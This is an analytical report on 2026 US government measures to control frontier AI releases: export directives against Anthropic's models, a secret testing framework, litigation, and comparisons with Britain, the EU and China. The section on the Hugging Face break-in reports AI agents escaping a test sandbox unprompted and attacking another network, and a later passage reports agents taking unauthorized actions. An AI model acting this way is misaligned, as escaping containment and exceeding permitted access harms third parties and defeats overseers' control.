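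OpenAI rated the model below "Critical" for cyber risk. Officials cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought this answered the question of whether the government was singling out Anthropic. It showed that officials wanted a say over other developers' releases too. But Anthropic received an order backed by penalties after its launch, whereas OpenAI received a request before its own. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight.

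### What export law can reach

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment.

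Export law mostly concerns things that move, such as a machine or a file. It also covers "deemed exports": giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. With an online model, the difficulty is to identify what the company has handed over. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities:

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Who is affected |
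|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff who can reach the weights; ordinary customers never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack | Arguable, because "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users, if filters fail to block those outputs |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software | All foreign users |

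Lutnick's letter applied to any use of the models. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation on military intelligence users. That regulation names specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is a poor basis for denying access to Canadians. Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supported some concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide license requirement.

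Treating access as an export is also new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such use under export controls, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

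Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access may eventually give a foreign developer part of the technology through distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing ordinary software a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The government's actual complaint was also about a jailbreak, which distillation does not require.

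Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export and emergency law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger cannot rely on the usual complaints about missing reasons or public comment. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and a court may never decide whether they were lawful. A license requirement for weights would probably survive a challenge, but one for all access looks much more vulnerable.

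### Could the government require approval of every release?

An "is informed" letter applies to one company and depends on foreigners being involved. A general rule requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model in the United States would need a different legal basis, and Trump's order does not claim one. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute.

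Congress could pass such a statute, as it has for new drugs and nuclear reactors. The agency in charge would normally have to propose rules, take comments and explain its choices. That can take a year or more, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. Congress could shorten the procedure. It could also write some of the standards itself, but it would then have to amend them often.

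The First Amendment is also a problem, because judges are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", orders that block speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Posting weights online for anyone to study is fairly close to publishing, while selling access to a service looks more like ordinary commerce.

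The nearest precedent is a 1999 ruling by a federal appeals panel that export rules on encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Where licensing covers speech, the Supreme Court has required clear standards, a fast decision and prompt review by a judge, and a secret threshold with no appeal would probably not meet those requirements.

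**Classifying research.** Officials could instead try to keep dangerous methods secret. The executive order on classified information applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not cover research that a company funds itself. Congress has allowed secrecy rules for some private work. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, even when a private person develops it, and the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

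A similar law for AI would raise the prior restraint problem most directly, because it would forbid researchers to publish. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. AI would also be harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts. Mythos Preview's hacking ability apparently came from its general skill at coding, so a secrecy order on whatever improved that ability might cover much of what makes a model useful. Approving finished products is therefore the more promising legal route, provided Congress authorizes it.

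### Is this licensing?

Lawfare traced the fear of "a de facto licensing regime" to the argument over the draft order. By October, another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, assumed that such a system existed.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepted that no single step amounted to licensing but argued that together they did. Officials had removed one company's models from the market, decided when another could launch, and helped decide who got early access. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In that respect the arrangement was worse than a normal license. A drugmaker knows what trials it has to run, whereas Anthropic had let the government test Fable and still lost it three days after launch.

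The administration responds that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Officials called the framework voluntary, and the June 12 letter relied on a separate power over exports. According to Sacks, the government used that power reluctantly, after Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. All this is consistent with the order's wording, but in September Lutnick explained the government's renewed trust in Anthropic by saying, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (quoted in Axios' *Lutnick*, 2026). A company that reads this will probably not regard the government's next request as optional.

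"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and early July. Whether the term still applies depends on how officials treat a developer that declines to join the framework, and there is no public example of that yet.

### Leverage over companies

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in May that vetting would let an administration extract concessions, because a laboratory would need approval before it could earn revenue from a model. Early concessions might serve the public, but later ones could concern what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress shared this worry, given Trump's earlier order on "woke AI". It also described a scenario in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, which nothing in the new order would prevent.

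The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) focused more on who would judge the models. CISA, one of the three agencies designing the tests, had lost a third of its staff. Sacks had helped stop the May version of the order with a phone call, and some developers had donated to Trump or his projects while asking for regulatory favors. A developer that strongly objected to a test result might therefore have more success appealing to the president than to the testers.

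By contrast, the "Chokepoint State" essay in Just Security argues that the large companies benefit, because they can help write the rules, help choose the partners and draw on the government's authority, while smaller competitors cannot. This is compatible with the warnings about coercion. OpenAI plainly disliked the delay to GPT-5.6, but it may still prefer a process that it knows well and its rivals do not.

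The concessions made public in June all concerned security, but changes that officials request informally may leave no public record. In August, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority the government relied on when it told a company to modify a model, and how it recorded such requests.

### Was there another tool?

Just Security's article on the June 12 order doubted that a better procedure was available, though some criticism of the order assumes one was. The article argued that Commerce might have only private, one-off letters to use unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, made the related point that the country had no trusted process for evaluating a frontier model and no proportionate remedy when someone found a problem.

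This explains well why officials used export controls, since the classified benchmark did not exist yet and the order gave them no power to stop a release, but it does less to justify how they used them. Lutnick could have limited the letter to the countries named in the regulation he cited, exempted Anthropic's staff from the start instead of two weeks later, or given the company a few days to test the claim. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could also publish a control based on technical criteria, using a temporary category in the export rules, which would let every developer know what was restricted.

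The administration was also partly responsible for its lack of tools. It had dropped Biden's export control on model weights in 2025 without adopting the replacement it promised, and it had not asked Congress for the power to pause releases. Anthropic itself had said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

Unpredictable controls can also harm security. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict American controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Washington's volatility undercut global safety and governance. The five senators said that a Chinese AI developer's shares roughly doubled after June 12. That rise reflects investors' expectations rather than customers'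 behavior, but a foreign hospital or bank that lost Fable overnight would have an obvious reason to keep a second supplier.

### What is known about the August framework

An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director went through it with companies at the White House. More than a dozen took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

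Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or were briefed:

| Subject | Reported | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Where "state of the art" begins |
| Tests | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities | The tasks and the threshold |
| Timing | Developers can submit a model up to 30 days early | What happens if the two sides still disagree at the end |
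| Early access | Federal agencies and trusted partners | Who the partners are, and whether allied governments qualify |
| Open models | Excluded | Whether officials will add them later |

Axios reported the definition of a covered model and noted that "state of the art" had no clear meaning. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes an account in which the 30-day period ends at public release, whereas in the order it ends at release to trusted partners. Without the framework's text, it is unclear which rule the framework follows.

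The exemption for open models is the strangest part, because nobody can withdraw published weights as Anthropic withdrew Fable. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. Officials may have thought they could wait because open models still lagged behind closed ones. They may also have wanted to avoid burdening American open models when Chinese ones would escape the tests. Within a day of the meeting, officials were reportedly considering extending the tests to open models.

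### The refusal to publish it

After Axios first reported the secrecy, sources said the document was being withheld for national security reasons and because it was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program works. That distinction seems right, because knowing how long a review takes or how a company can appeal doesn't help a hacker.

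Secrecy may also keep companies out of a voluntary program. Semafor reported in *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* a worry that firms left out of the briefing would not submit models because they knew too little about the process. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent, and described a coalition of left and right that wanted the text published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that unpublished rules are contrary to the rule of law.

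The public also got less information about test results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The text was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

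On September 15 the group narrowed its request to four subjects:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms for companies that join Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws;
- the identity of the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for both programs.

On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. The withheld records include the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

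The government cited three exemptions for that document. The first covers properly classified information, the second covers information that another statute keeps secret, and the third mainly covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The deliberations exemption looks like a poor fit for a finished policy that officials had presented to outside companies. The classification exemption alone could be enough to withhold the document if a judge accepts that all seven pages qualify. Judges usually defer to the government on classification, but they can ask whether it could release part of a document.

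### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, while the framework was still in preparation, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment. Without being told to, AI agents escaped and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic disclosed a similar incident, and in early August Meta became the third major developer to report one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

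The break-in made it harder to argue that the government should stay out. The senators' August 3 letter, U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), described the break-in and insisted that Washington "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". The same senators attacked the June restrictions as opaque and unpredictable. After July, much of the debate shifted from whether the government should act to how it should act.

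The incident also exposed a gap in the order. Its framework covers models that a developer is about to give to outsiders, but these agents did their damage during an internal test, so thirty days of access before release would not have prevented it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. These measures would address the problem more directly than a longer review before release.

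The senators wrote in their letter that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help. This complicates the case for strict safeguards, since filters that cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder may push defenders toward less restricted products. Anthropic had just made its filter stricter to satisfy the government, so officials who demand tighter filters also need a way for defenders to get around them quickly.

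### Congress and the position in early December

The senators called for a public framework in law and asked the administration to answer nine questions within 30 days. They asked what standard applies when the government restricts a model, which officials decide, how a company can present evidence or appeal, and how the government distinguishes a minor jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

Two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the bipartisan House FRONTIER Act, were early attempts to set rules for frontier models and for government intervention. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to go further and combine a temporary power to restrict a model with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would strengthen the legal basis for an order like the one of June 12 by letting Commerce regulate foreigners'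 remote use of controlled technology, but it would not create a testing system.

The developers disagreed about what Congress should do. Yicai reported that OpenAI wanted one national standard that would replace state laws. Anthropic supported mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases, but opposed overriding state laws unless the federal standard was at least as strong. Google proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open models.

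By early December, Congress had not enacted a testing requirement. The framework remained voluntary, and the administration was still withholding its text. The Commerce Department had also kept the right to reimpose a license requirement on Anthropic's models. A developer could legally release a powerful new closed model in the United States without government permission, but doing so would be a considerable risk. The developer could not look up the standard that officials would apply or be sure that passing their tests would protect it afterward.

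## How Britain, the European Union and China handle the same choices

Britain, the European Union and China also have to decide which models to guard and who may limit the government's own use of them. Because Britain and the EU get most of their frontier AI from American companies, much of their policy aims to keep access to it. China has strong developers of its own and requires them to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

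| | What officials mainly protect | From whom | Government approval before release | Who may limit government use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The best closed models | Foreign states and criminals | Not required, though officials have blocked access afterward | Agencies, Congress and courts; suppliers by contract, if the agency agrees |
| Britain | Public services, networks and early access to American models | Criminals, hostile states and AI agents that exceed their instructions | Not required | Ministers and Parliament; suppliers by contract |
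| European Union | The public and the weights of the largest models | Thieves, insiders and, since June 2026, a sudden cutoff by Washington | Not required, but developers must do their own tests | EU law for civilian work; national governments for defense and national security |
| China | Political order and AI expertise | Domestic critics and foreign rivals | Required for services offered to the public | The Communist Party and the state |

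The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has no known public equivalent in Britain, the EU or China. Britain and the EU's members are smaller customers with less power to dictate terms, and a Chinese company could hardly refuse its government in public.

### Britain's tester and customer

On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Maginative's *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*, the institute would not prioritize bias or free speech, and a new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior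 ministry.

Ian Hogarth, the chair of the AI Security Institute, said it had focused on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was disappointed by what it saw as a pivot away from safety, UKAuthority reported. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more concerned about the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning toward military and intelligence uses of frontier models, and warned that the models' cyber weaknesses could threaten national security.

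The government also signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Meyer (2025) reported the agreement and the institute's change of focus as separate events, but the technology department's announcement of the institute's new name included a supplier's promise to keep working with the institute (DSIT, 2025). In July 2025 the government signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI.

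This gives the government a conflict of interest. Ministers who have promised to use a company's model to improve public services have a reason to hope the model passes its tests. The institute also relies on companies' goodwill for access, so it has a reason not to embarrass them.

There is little public sign that this has softened the institute's findings. In August 2026 its testers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorized actions in the laboratory. Weeks later, Anthropic released a new model without giving it to the institute first. No public evidence connects the two events, but a tester with no legal right to access models has to consider, before it publishes, that a developer might respond by withholding the next one.

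### Access by consent

Until autumn 2026 the voluntary arrangement seemed to work well. By November 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute had also become the most detailed public source on models' hacking abilities.

The institute then lost early access to several models within a month. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model to approved partners on September 1, although comparable American organizations got access, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office did not criticize the company, and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety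 testing body*).

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models. This time the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

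The order matters because the British get no time with a model before release if the company launches it as soon as the Americans finish. The United States then also loses the benefit of early testing by the British institute, which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had predicted more refusals and called any British strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The reversal counts against his prediction of more refusals, but the White House could easily make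 the same request again.

### Would a British law help?

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Labour had passed no such law by December 2026.

On October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own products. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he promised a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Within two weeks, the government proposed a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, says the clause would give ministers broad discretion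 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous system. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, also called for testing before release to become the norm.

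On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test. He feared that Britain might pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials had a similar worry about the institute's early access. Rejecting the duty does not necessarily contradict the new clause, because a minister can hold a power to inspect in reserve without making every developer submit every model.

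Reynolds is right that a developer could respond by leaving Britain out of a launch. But Britain had no such law in September, and the institute lost early access anyway. A law would help more if the company itself is reluctant to share the model, because Parliament can make testing a condition of selling in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But if the US government forbids the company to share the model, the company cannot obey both governments, and it would probably give up the smaller market.

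None of this directly limits what the British government does with AI. Departments must obey general laws, such as those on data protection and human rights, and otherwise follow guidance that ministers can change. The Ministry of Defence published its own rules on dependable AI in 2024. Most AI-specific limits on British forces therefore come from department policy, as they do for American forces.

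### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU has done more by statute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. By the rule of thumb for training, a model with a trillion parameters would reach it after about 1.7 trillion tokens:

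6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides some detail. Signatories agree to protect unreleased weights from insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers they expect, which is close to RAND's level 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

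From August 2, 2026, the act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These formal powers are much stronger than any in the United States, where the security partnerships in Memorandum 11 are voluntary. But the act's duties apply to models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer that gives a new model only to American partners would probably have no such duties, even if criminals could later use a copy to attack European hospitals.

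The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. The act does cover AI used in policing, border control and welfare. It bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and classes many other government uses as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

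Suppose a government buys one model for three offices. The army can use it to select targets, subject only to national law. If the police use it to assess suspects, the act applies, and a minister cannot waive it the way a Pentagon board can waive department policy. If the domestic intelligence service uses it to sort the same suspects, the government can argue that the work is national security and so outside the act. The word "exclusively" limits this argument, because a system that the police also use loses the exemption. Even so, as in the United States, the most secret work has the weakest protection.

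The act also leaves suppliers free to set usage policies. It does not require them to permit every lawful use, though it does not stop a defense ministry from insisting that they do.

### Allies react to the June withdrawals

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 because of the US government's order, and everyone lost access, including US allies. Chatham House noted that the ban covered the cyber defenders of US partners.

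Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied the White House for a British exemption. The Telegraph quoted an unnamed source as saying there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Officials indicated that any relief would more likely apply to every country than to Britain alone (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of the month, roughly as the officials had indicated.

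The European Commission responded cautiously. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder reported. The Commission then raised the matter with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access itself (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

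French politicians were much angrier. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), published three days after the order, argued that the long-feared American "kill switch" had become real. It cited earlier cases, such as Adobe suspending its services in Venezuela in 2019 and US sanctions cutting off a French judge at the International Criminal Court from American digital services.

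The council also interpreted the order as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from distilling the models, which goes beyond the reasons Commerce gave. The council had better support for its practical advice that public bodies should favor European suppliers and that governments should reserve some of their computing power for frontier research.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) was calmer, arguing that most European businesses did not need Anthropic's best models and that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available. European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services. The article correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order also locked out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed. The exception was cyber defense, where even a few weeks' delay could leave flaws open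 to attack.

AI Frontiers proposed that Europe build data centers that American developers need, which would give Washington more reason not to cut Europe off. The French council warned that hosting a model in France would not stop anyone from disabling it. Both arguments are sound, but the second matters more in an emergency. In June, Anthropic wanted to resume serving its customers but could not, so a company's interest in the European market offers little protection against a direct order from its own government.

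A European frontier model would offer more protection but would cost an enormous amount. AI Frontiers noted that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defense budget, and was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In the meantime, European governments can reduce the damage by making sure important services can switch models quickly.

### China: approval for public services

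China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. The next year it required developers of generative AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that registration turned into licensing as regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, was warning Americans against government vetting, but describes the Chinese system fairly.

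Chinese officials justify the 2023 rules as protecting national security and the public interest while encouraging innovation. The rules require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might subvert the state. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to test for this with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

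The French council wrote that the American approach now "closely mirrors" China's, because in both countries the state asserts control over the best models. The resemblance is limited, however, because China's approval is compulsory and covers political opinions, while the American framework is voluntary and, as far as outsiders know, tests hacking ability. China's system is more predictable in one respect, since Chinese developers can read the test standard, while American developers cannot look up their government's threshold. But regulators in Beijing can ask for more than the standard requires, and developers have no independent court to appeal to.

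### Guarding people more than weights

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. They can still keep rivals from learning how to build the next model, and much of that knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

The government has gradually tightened its control over those people. In 2025 officials advised, but did not require, leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them (GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*). During a later official review of Manus, a maker of AI agents, its chief executive and chief researcher could not leave the country, according to heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*.

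Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited anonymous sources in reporting that, by May 2026, some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Tom's Hardware noted that no official guidance explained which jobs were covered, and that an earlier rule had only required some engineers to report their travel plans.

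New rules on outbound investment, in force since July 1, also restrict sending technical staff abroad to pass on technology that China does not allow companies to export (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

These controls may keep some secrets in China, but they also give engineers who want international careers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. Biden's Memorandum 25 treated foreign talent as an American advantage, and China's restrictions could add to that advantage if the United States remains willing to admit the people who leave.

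### Government and army use in China

Chinese government offices adopted domestic models quickly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The next month, officials in Shenzhen's Futian district began using DeepSeek-based assistants for administrative tasks. In October 2025, national regulators issued guidelines telling offices to use models to assist staff, guard against false answers and keep state secrets out of unclassified systems. The guidelines resemble OMB's rules for agencies, but outsiders are less able to check whether offices follow them.

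Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen of the Chinese army's purchasing notices that year also mentioned DeepSeek. The notices show what units wanted to buy, but do not prove that the systems work or that soldiers use them.

A supplier's usage policy can do little once its model's weights are public. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not take the model back. Chinese suppliers have even less say over their own government, because a 2017 law obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. The Communist Party can restrain the army's use of AI, but no company, court or opposition party can force it to.

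### How Chinese scholars read the American measures

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai analyzed the June documents in detail in *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The paper argues that the United States is combining light regulation of industry with strong government intervention on security. It describes Memorandum 11 as leaving suppliers less room to keep "independent red lines". Both readings are fair and close to what many American critics wrote.

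The Fudan researchers also expect access to frontier AI to split into blocs, with allies inside and developing countries shut out. Chinese officials make a similar case. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The researchers' prediction fits the American plan for trusted partners, but not the June 12 order, which treated Britain and France the same as China.

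The Fudan paper does not discuss China's own travel limits or approval rules, which also restrict who can share in AI. Its warning about military AI applies to both countries. If both sides use models to read intelligence faster in a crisis, a false alarm could spread before anyone checks it, and their armed forces have no well-developed channel for explaining an AI failure to each other.
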